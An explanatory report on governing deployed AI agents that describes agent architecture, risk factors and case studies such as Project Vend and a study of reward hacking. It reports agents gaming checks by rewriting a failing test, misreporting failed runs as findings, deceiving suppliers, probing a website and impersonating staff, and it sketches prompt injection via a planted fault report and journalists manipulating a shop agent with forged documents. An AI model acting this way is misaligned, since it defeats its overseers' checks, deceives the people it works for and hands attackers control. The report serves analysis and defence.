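# Governing the Deployment of AI Agents: Balancing Usefulness and Risk

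## What an AI agent is and what can go wrong when it acts

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, over several steps, towards a goal that someone has set. While a chatbot answers a question and then waits, an agent can search the web, edit a file, send an email or make a payment, then choose its next step based on the result. Most agents that companies now deploy run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and generate text, including computer code. Software agents that follow fixed rules are far older, and there is no consensus on what separates an agent from ordinary software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, bases its working definition on features that agents usually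 share: some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps.

That independence makes an agent useful, but it also creates much of the danger. An organisation that deploys an agent has to choose how much freedom to give it, who supervises it, and who is accountable for any damage. Governments have to choose how many of those decisions to leave to the organisation.

Suppose an online retailer uses a software engineering agent to maintain its shop's code. The agent can read the company's files, run code and release changes to the live site. An employee asks it to fix a fault that makes the checkout page charge some customers the wrong sales tax.

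### The parts of an agent

IMDA counts eight parts in a typical agent, and the tax repair uses all of them. The *model* is the language model that interprets the employee's request and works out what to do. The agent's builder writes the *instructions* once, in ordinary language, and the model receives them every time. They might be to maintain the shop's code, keep to the house style and leave customer records alone. *Memory* holds what the agent has found so far and sometimes notes from earlier jobs, such as the name of the file that contains the tax rates. *Planning* is the model's ability to turn a request into a series of steps. For the tax repair, the steps might be to find the tax calculation, reproduce the fault, change the code, run the tests and release the new version.

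A model on its own only produces text. *Tools* turn that text into action. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to open a file, and ordinary software carries it out and sends back the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, repeating this until it treats the job as done. *Protocols* are shared formats for these messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by the AI company Anthropic, connects agents to tools. A company can also have one agent supervise several specialists, or have a group of agents hand work back and forth, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another.

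The remaining parts are for safety and reliability. *Controls* limit what the agent can do. Access controls restrict which files and systems it can reach, guardrails automatically check for unsafe instructions or actions, and approval rules make the agent stop until a person agrees. *Logs* record what the agent did at each step, so that an engineer can later work out why the tax rate changed.

### Action-space and autonomy

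Two agents with the same eight parts can differ greatly in what they can do, and IMDA describes this difference along two dimensions. An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its *autonomy* is the degree to which it decides how to reach the goal without human approval. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 publicly available agent tools, makes the same distinction, with tools defining the action-space and the system's configuration determining the autonomy. Voice assistants such as Siri ask the user for input at most steps, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can carry out many steps from one prompt and has a mode that skips permission requests.

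The two dimensions vary independently, as IMDA's four versions of a software engineering agent show:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees a list of the files but needs approval to open any of them; cannot change files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with a person's approval at each step, a fixed procedure, or both |
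| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes by itself |

An agent with wide access and little autonomy can repair the retailer's tax fault, but someone has to attend to every step. If the agent instead has full autonomy but read-only access, it can find the fault unaided, and an engineer still has to write the fix. Access and autonomy also affect risk in different ways. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect how severe a failure is, and autonomy among those that make a failure more likely.

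The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its action-space. One tool may only look up a tax rate, while a single "computer use" tool, which lets the agent move the mouse, click and type, allows it to do nearly everything a person could do at the same machine. Stein also distinguishes a third property, goal complexity, which is how ambitious an objective the agent can pursue over a long period. This depends on the model and its memory, so a retailer that switches to a better model can make its agent more powerful without changing any permissions.

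### Who supplies an agent and who controls what

Several parties each control a different part of how the retailer's agent works. The *model provider* trains the underlying model, which shapes what the model tends to do and refuse, and can add safeguards. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's safeguards for that model automatically send many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. The *system provider* builds the agent from a model, instructions and tools, and picks the default settings. IMDA's guidance now treats the companies that run agent platforms as a separate party. The *deployer*, here the retailer, connects the agent to its own files and accounts, and chooses which actions need approval and which employees may use the agent. Those employees decide what to ask the agent to do.

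Tools often come from other people. Stein found that their publishers included agent developers, software firms, an established bank and open-source programmers. One company can also hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and builds Claude Code, and a retailer that assembled its own agent would be both system provider and deployer.

Nobody in the chain sees or controls the whole agent. The retailer cannot inspect how the provider trained the model, and the provider did not choose which of the retailer's passwords the agent can read. IMDA treats a bought-in agent as a risk factor in itself because the buyer sees and controls less of it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) raises the further risk that many of an organisation's agents run on the same model, so that one flaw in it affects all of them at once.

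### Kinds of harm

IMDA sorts the harms into five kinds. *Erroneous actions* are mistakes, such as changing the tax rate for the wrong country. *Unauthorised actions* fall outside the agent's permissions, such as releasing a correct fix without the sign-off that company policy requires. *Biased or unfair actions* are more obvious in hiring, grants or the choice of suppliers, but a coding agent that sorts fault reports could also leave one group of customers waiting longer than another. *Data breaches* include leaking customer details and, because agents can write data as well as read it, wrongly altering them. *Disruption of connected systems* includes deleting a code base or sending a payment service so many requests that it fails. One action can belong to several kinds.

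Some of these failures have already happened. Stein cites agents in live use that mistakenly deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, an incident report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three events in October 2026. Agents probed the group's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during a third-party evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The agents did not reach any private data.

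How much harm an error does depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. The retailer can restore yesterday's version of its checkout page in minutes. Refunding several thousand customers takes longer, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

### Prompt injection

The faults above can arise without an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material an agent reads, which causes the agent to follow that person's instructions. This works because the model receives the retailer's orders, the employee's request, the contents of a file and a web page as text through the same channel. It has no dependable way to distinguish a command from the retailer from one that happens to appear in a document.

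Suppose the agent reads fault reports that customers submit through a web form. An attacker submits one about the tax error and adds a paragraph telling automated assistants that the repair requires them to post the shop's database password in a public reply. A human engineer would dismiss this request, but a model may follow it as part of the job.

As Stein explains, the attack works only if the agent comes across the hostile text and has a tool with which to act on it, such as one that sends email or money. The agent is more likely to come across such text if it browses the open web or uses other general-purpose tools. An agent that reads only files from trusted colleagues is a harder target, and one that cannot send or change anything can do little damage by itself even if it is fooled. This is one reason so many safeguards limit access.

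### How an early error spreads

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody reads it, but an agent may build on its own error, taking further steps that each make sense given the one before. In the tax case, say the agent opens an out-of-date document and concludes that the rate is 7%, when it is 8%. It rewrites the calculation to match, and one of the shop's automatic tests, which expects 8%, fails. The agent treats the rate as settled, so it changes the test to expect 7%. All tests now pass, including the one that should have caught the mistake, and the agent releases the change. Then it saves the 7% figure to its notes, where a second agent reads it and uses it to prepare invoices.

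Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a real case of the same pattern. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the other models' text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

An agent is more likely to make a mistake on a task with more steps. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it completes 20 steps without a mistake is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. Real agents can do better than this because they often notice and fix their own mistakes, or worse because an uncorrected mistake makes later ones more likely. IMDA also points out that agents make decisions so fast that oversight may not catch a bad one before it does harm.

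### How capable and how widely used agents are

By late 2026, agents can do a good deal of professional work but still fail at much of it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's results, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

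Epoch AI's test on its own work is harsher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. In an earlier round, published in October, Hong and colleagues gave the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65%. The score is the share of the marking criteria that the work met, and the researchers stress that 65% is still a failed task, which a manager would reject or send back. They found the models better at clearly defined jobs than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. They had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 already did it acceptably on most first tries. These models are good enough for deployers to find them worth using, but somebody has to check their work.

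Estimates of AI adoption vary with who is surveyed. In McKinsey's annual survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions against reading it as a count of all firms. According to official statistics in *The Agentic Economy* (2026), only 20% of EU enterprises used AI of any kind in 2025.

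Use of OpenAI's Codex, an agent for coding and other office work, has grown fast from a small base. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1% of its individual users. The share of individual Codex users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

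The way agents use tools is also changing. Stein estimates that tools that alter something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, so it doesn't measure how often agents actually called each tool. Software work made up 90% of those downloads, so the retailer's agent is fairly typical for now. The number of agents may soon matter as much as their ability. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

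### Technical mitigation and governance

An organisation can respond to these risks through technical mitigation or governance, which people often confuse. Technical mitigation changes what the agent does or can do. For example, the model provider can train the model to resist injected commands, or the retailer can remove the release tool or run the agent in an isolated environment where it cannot affect other systems. Governance determines who may deploy which agent, under what conditions, and who is accountable for the result.

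The World Economic Forum sees the larger gap in governance. It found that the companies it worked with understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should have authority to do in a given workflow. The Forum compares taking on an agent to hiring an employee, whose duties, access and supervision change as trust grows. But it notes that an agent, unlike an employee, has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. To make up for this, it wants every deployment to have named owners who define the agent's role, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise actions with serious consequences and approve any important change.

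At the retailer, a release tool that stays locked until an engineer clicks "approve" is a technical mitigation. The company still has to choose that engineer, give her time to read the change, and decide who may waive the step when the team is busy and who deals with customers who paid the wrong tax. Without these decisions, the company may not keep the lock in place for long. A policy without a lock is also weak, because it relies on the model to obey a written instruction. IMDA advises deployers to build approval into the system where they can, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. Because the software and the organisation depend on each other, some researchers argue for analysing them as a single socio-technical system.

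## Deciding what counts as the system: the model, the software or the organisation around it

Suppose the retailer's agent has charged thousands of customers the wrong sales tax, and the company asks an engineer to find out why. She could test how readily the language model relies on out-of-date documents. She could examine the software around the model, which let the agent rewrite the test that should have caught the error. Or she could ask who in the company gave the agent permission to release code, and why nobody was assigned to review its changes. Her choice will largely determine whether she recommends a different model, tighter permissions or a new division of work.

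Analysing an agent as a socio-technical system means examining the model, the software and the organisation together, on the view that outcomes depend on how a technology interacts with the people, rules and organisations around it. The choice of what counts as the system affects what a deployer tests before using an agent and whom a regulator inspects.

### From coal mines to software

The idea goes back to *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), in which Eric Trist, a psychologist, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, asked why new machinery in British coal mines had brought disappointing output and unhappy workers. Under the older methods, a few miners worked their own short stretch of coal, did every job themselves and needed little supervision. Mechanical cutters and conveyors let miners work a single face nearly 200 yards long, and managers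 split the job into three shifts. One shift cut the coal, one moved the conveyor forward, and one shovelled the coal onto it. The shifts hardly met, and a careless cut by one group made the shovelling harder for another. Trist and Bamforth traced low output, absence and stress-related illness to this arrangement.

*Organizational Choice* (1963), by Trist and colleagues, compared two groups of miners who used the same equipment in the same seam. The group that shared the tasks and the pay produced more coal and missed fewer shifts than the group with fixed roles. The machines did not require fixed roles, and a manager who looked only at the machinery could not have explained the difference in results.

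Nancy Leveson, an engineer now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied similar thinking to accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), she and Clark Turner studied a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of the software errors behind the overdoses also existed in an older machine, the Therac-20, where it hurt nobody because hardware locks prevented an overdose. The manufacturer had left those locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Operators saw so many cryptic error messages that they had got used to continuing treatment despite them, and the company at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. A review of the code alone could have found the error in both machines without explaining why only one was deadly.

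Leveson's general theory, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst starts with the losses to prevent and works out which conditions lead to them. She then maps everyone and everything that can keep those conditions from arising, from software up through operators and managers to the regulator. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a picture of the process it controls. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, harmful in itself, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or not long enough. If a controller's picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. At the retailer, an engineer who sees "all tests passed" and approves the release has followed the procedure, but she does not know that the agent changed one of the tests.

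Andrew Selbst and four colleagues brought this tradition to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They criticised a habit that serves computer scientists well elsewhere, abstraction, which means treating a component as a set of inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. They named five resulting errors:

- The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A developer can show that a score predicting reoffending is fair, but if judges follow it for some defendants and override it for others, the sentences may still be unfair.
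- The *portability trap* is assuming that a tool built for one setting will work in another.
- The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social idea such as fairness.
- The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how people change their behaviour once the tool arrives.
- The *solutionism trap* is forgetting that the best answer may involve no new technology.

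Selbst and his colleagues were writing about systems that made predictions, which a person then usually acted on. The framing trap still matters for agents, which act by themselves, because people write an agent's instructions, grant its permissions, send it messages and decide whether to read what it produces.

### The case for treating agents this way

Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, make the broadest version of the claim, that algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms jointly produce an agent's behaviour and its effects. They compared 20 surveys of the field from 2025 and found that most concentrated on architecture and applications. Those that covered ethics or law seldom connected it to design decisions, though the two can be closely linked. For example, deciding whether the retailer's agent keeps notes between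 jobs also determines how long customer details stay in the system and whether anyone can later explain a wrong invoice. Donta and colleagues' own survey organises the issues but cannot establish how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its surroundings.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises "artifact-centric" regulation, which attaches legal duties to a distinct technical object. The paper's main example is the EU's AI Act, which ranks AI systems largely by their intended use and singles out the riskiest models largely by the computing power used to train them. Both measures assume that somebody can identify the risk before the product reaches the market and that this risk will stay roughly the same afterwards.

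An agent's risk also depends on its tools, its permissions and where it works, all of which a deployer can change quickly. Suppose the retailer connects its coding agent to the payroll database to fix a fault there. The model and the stated purpose of maintaining the company's code are unchanged, but the agent can now expose every employee's bank details. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that in such a case the risk grows while the legal duties stay the same.

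They propose that regulators look beyond the agent itself to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what it does, and use the law that already governs these, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. They leave the details to later work. They also consider the approach of California and New York, which place duties on large developers rather than on particular models. This avoids some of the problems of classification but may miss highly capable agents from small companies.

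### Dangers that travel with the model

There is a good case for concentrating on the model instead. A model's abilities and many of its tendencies come from training, so they are present wherever a company uses it. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous in a plain chat window, even if it has no tools and its deployer is careful. Only the model provider can retrain it. A regulator can also examine a few providers far more easily than thousands of deployers, most of whom could not test a model properly.

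Some of the best evidence for this view comes from tests that keep the setting fixed and change the model. Andon Labs, a company that studies how well agents run businesses, gives each model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a simulated vending machine. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three models over six runs each. GPT-6 Sol had the highest average final balance, at $14,428, compared with $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three deceived their suppliers in different ways. Claude made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

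Training may explain part of this. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse at the simulated business than the older Opus 4.6. Between the two releases, Anthropic had removed training on business skills and on standing up to hostile agents. Andon Labs believes this training had made the model more profitable and less honest. Claude Opus 5 then beat the other models in the test, and also lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds.

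The instruction to make as much money as possible is part of the setting, and models might deceive less in a shop with different instructions. But all three models got the same instruction, so the differences between them must come largely from the models. A deployer therefore cannot assume that good management will make any model safe. This is compatible with the socio-technical view, which counts the model as part of the system, but it means that inspecting the deployer cannot replace testing the model itself.

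### Where the system ends, and who answers for it

Another objection is that a wider definition of the system has no natural boundary. The retailer's agent depends on its provider's training data, the publishers of its tools, the customers who write fault reports, the company's staffing budget and the tax code. Nobody can analyse all of that, and an analyst who is free to choose the boundary can influence the conclusion. A model is at least a definite object that a provider can test, assign a version number and withdraw.

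But stopping at the model is also a choice of boundary, and in the Therac-25 case an analysis of the software alone would have overlooked the missing locks. Leveson's method sets the boundary by starting from a particular loss and including whoever can help to cause or prevent it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a simpler rule and include all the agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. At a company where one agent registers new employees, another gives them computer access and a third sets up their pay, the three count as one system. Reid and colleagues argue that such a group can fail even if each agent is safe by itself, for instance because the agents repeat one another's mistakes instead of checking them.

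Their rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out agents that belong to other companies, and they deliberately pay little attention to the people who work with the agents. An attacker who writes to the retailer through its web form would fall outside the boundary. The critics are therefore right that the socio-technical view does not set a boundary by itself. An analyst has to choose one for each decision and give the reasons.

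The other worry is that when everyone contributed to an outcome, each can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing, using the Therac-25 as one example. Gardhouse and colleagues find it in the supply chain for agents, where no company has a complete view. Tool publishers are an awkward case because they can affect what an agent does but often fall outside the AI Act's main categories.

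Explaining an accident and deciding who must answer for it are separate tasks. Investigators of a plane crash may list a dozen causes, but the airline still owes the passengers' families compensation. A narrow analysis does not reliably protect accountability. Nissenbaum warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat, and "the model made a mistake" is a convenient explanation for a manager who gave an agent too much access.

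This reply works only if somebody assigns the responsibility to people who can act on it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act expects companies further down the chain to manage risks using information from those above them. A deployer that gets this information late, or has no technical means to override the agent, is formally responsible but can do little to manage the risks.

### An agent runs a shop

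Project Vend shows how hard it can be to separate the model from its setting. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the chat service Slack. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and, for a time, told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

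Anthropic put many of these mistakes down to the software around the model, which had poor search tools and no system for keeping track of customers. But it suspected that the discounts came from Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which may have made it too quick to agree to requests.

For the second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also rewrote the instructions, added tools and appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as "CEO". Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic then invited journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* to try both versions in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine, described the result in an article that To Vima, a Greek news outlet, also carried. The two versions and the two settings give four results to compare:

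| | Anthropic's offices | *Wall Street Journal* newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| **First version** (Sonnet 3.7, few tools) | Lost money through discounts and sales below cost | Followed its rules with a handful of users; with nearly 70, cut all prices to zero and ended up more than $1,000 in the red |
| **Improved version** (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5; more tools, "CEO" agent) | Few loss-making weeks, but staff could still fool it | Followed its rules for a while; made everything free after a reporter forged board documents |

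Gardhouse and colleagues introduce their argument with the same experiment, but they attribute the $1,000 loss, the free PlayStation 5 and the live fish to the improved system. In Stern's account, all three happened under the first version. Attributing them to the improved system makes the upgrade seem to have achieved almost nothing outside Anthropic's offices.

The setting affected how well the agent performed. The first version did badly in both places, but in the newsroom it failed within days. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* notes that the agent could also spend up to $80 at a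 time on its own in the newsroom, while in Anthropic's offices it had to check with a person before every purchase.

It is harder to tell how much the better models helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The customers' behaviour had changed too, as Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

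In all four cases, people could talk the agent into things, and Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the problems. This weakness seems to have come from the model, while the setting determined how many people exploited it and what it cost. Stern reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the newsroom failure may also have happened because the message history grew longer than the model could keep track of. If so, the failure was partly a result of heavy use.

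A later trial suggests that the weakness is not permanent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested a newer Andon Labs agent. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had never made when it received dozens of requests at once. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs and so has a stake in the answer, told *Fortune* that he doubted humans could run the original office machine much better, though he admitted that shops and cafés are messier. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a report from September that found the company's shop without customers and losing money fast.

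### Cheating among 20,000 agents

Project Vend changed too many things at once to separate their effects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separates effects by design, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each "agent" is one working session of a model, and about 80% of the sessions used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

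Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Its instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected".

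These results all come from gpt-5.6-luna, though from several different experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
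| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had assessed it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid traced the cheating in the second row to the sentence about acceptance, not to being in a team. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 when agents in a team saw an empty record without it. The first instances of cheating therefore came from something a person had written in the instructions.

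When the record included a single accepted cheat by another agent, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

So whether agents cheated depended on both the model and the group. The same model cheated rarely in one setting and almost always in another, and within a single setting one model nearly always cheated while another never did. Testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would have made it look fairly safe, and inspecting the team's rules would have turned up a clear ban on cheating. Predicting the outcome required knowing the model, the wording about acceptance and what was already in the shared record.

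Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of the cheat. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why they copied identical code much more often when it was labelled accepted. The cheat also shows agents how to pass a problem that no honest solution can, which would explain why many copied cheats labelled rejected. If both are right, rejecting bad work is not enough to stop it spreading while other agents can still read it.

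In a further experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, planted one cheater and let each agent see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Across 12 such networks, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

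The effect was also largely confined to a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A deployer can start a new session between jobs without changing the model, and this may remove much of the problem.

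These rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude's perfect record is not a guarantee either. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted "solutions" to the other 34.

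In real incidents, it is hard to tell whether agents influenced one another or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about agents that shared exploits on a message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments largely avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

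### Drawing the boundary

Both experiments favour the wider frame for decisions about deployment, with the model as one part that needs tests of its own. That still leaves the deployer to decide where the system ends. A practical way to do this is to name one harm and then list who can change the agent's actions, who is affected and who can stop it. For the retailer and the wrong tax rate, the lists might look like this:

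| Party | Can change what the agent does | Affected by the wrong rate | Can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, by updating the model | Barely | Yes, by cutting off access, but it cannot see the shop |
| System provider | Yes, through instructions, tools and default settings | Barely | Perhaps, if it hosts the agent |
| Engineer on call | Yes, through permissions and approvals | Yes, has to repair the damage | Yes, by revoking the agent's passwords |
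| Employee who requested the fix | Yes, through the wording of the request | Slightly | Only if the company has given them a way |
| Customers | Yes, through the fault reports that the agent reads | Yes, they pay the wrong amount | No |
| Invoicing agent | Yes, if the two agents share notes | Yes, it copies the error | No |
| Tax authority | Only indirectly, by changing the rules | Yes, it receives the wrong amount | No |

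The lists are most useful where they differ. Customers can influence the agent and suffer from its mistakes, but they cannot stop it. The retailer therefore needs to treat fault reports as untrusted text and provide a complaints channel that reaches the engineer on call. The engineer can stop the agent, but only if she learns about the error in time. The invoicing agent would be easy to overlook because it belongs to another department, but it can spread the wrong rate even after someone has fixed the checkout page.

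Anyone who can change or stop the agent belongs inside the system boundary, even if they work for another company. People who are only affected by the agent do not need a role in running it, but someone inside the boundary must be responsible for hearing from them. The retailer can leave out a party if nothing that party might realistically do would change the harm. If the retailer depends on an outsider it cannot control, such as a model provider that may update the model without warning, it can write down its assumptions and check whether they remain true.

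In the newsroom, the first list would have grown from a handful of people to nearly 70 when Stern's colleagues joined the Slack channel, even though the model and the software had not changed. A deployer should therefore redo the lists when the agent gets new users, as well as when it gets a new model, tool or permission.

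## Deciding whether to use an agent and how much freedom to give it

Once the retailer knows who and what belongs to the system, it can ask whether the job needs an agent. Ordinary software can add sales tax to every order at a known rate. It does this the same way each time, costs almost nothing to run and has no language model for an attacker to manipulate.

### Agent or fixed workflow

The World Economic Forum suggests asking whether the organisation can define success without specifying every step. If a programmer can write out all the steps, as with looking up a tax rate in a table, a script will do. But an engineer investigating why some customers pay the wrong rate can describe a working checkout page without being able to list in advance which files to open, because each discovery changes where to look next. Even a complex task, such as a payroll run with hundreds of steps, may not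 need an agent if the steps can be written out in advance.

A middle option is for software to fix the order of the steps and a model to do the work within each one. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users, and 16 had chosen this kind of structure. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Bank of Singapore describes a similar design in IMDA's guidance. The bank's agents draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth, but they cannot start work on their own, and staff make every decision about the customer.

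A fixed workflow is poorly suited to cases that need an unforeseen step, but staff know what each stage should produce and can check it. Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up capability because reliability was their hardest problem. The retailer could use a fixed workflow to sort incoming fault reports by topic and reserve the agent for repairs.

### What raises the risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact, meaning how bad a failure would be, and likelihood. Its main factors, with its own examples, are these:

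| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions | Impact |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data | Impact |
| Write access | Reads a database | Changes a database | Impact |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the company | Impact |
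| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Uses its own judgement at every step | Likelihood |
| Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced policy on sharing data | Likelihood |
| Outside systems | Uses an internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web or sends data to other companies | Both |

Connecting an agent to outside systems adds risk in two ways. Incoming text can carry a prompt injection, and the agent can use outgoing connections to leak data or overload someone else's service.

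IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. At the retailer, one route runs from a customer's fault report to the coding agent, into that agent's notes, and then to the invoicing agent.

The factors have no weights, so two managers could disagree about whether the same agent is safe enough. A rough calculation can show where their judgments differ.

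### When automation pays

If a clerk spends $20 worth of time on a task that an agent can do for $1, automation saves $19. If the agent makes an error with probability *p*, and each error costs *L*, the average gain per task is *s* − *pL*, where *s* is the saving. Automation therefore pays when *p* is below *s*/*L*.

If an error costs $50 to reverse, the agent can be wrong up to 38% of the time (19 ÷ 50) before the company loses money. If an error is irreversible and costs $20,000, the limit is 0.095%, or about one error in 1,050 tasks. An agent that errs on 1% of tasks would gain the company $18.50 per task in the first case and cost it $181 per task in the second.

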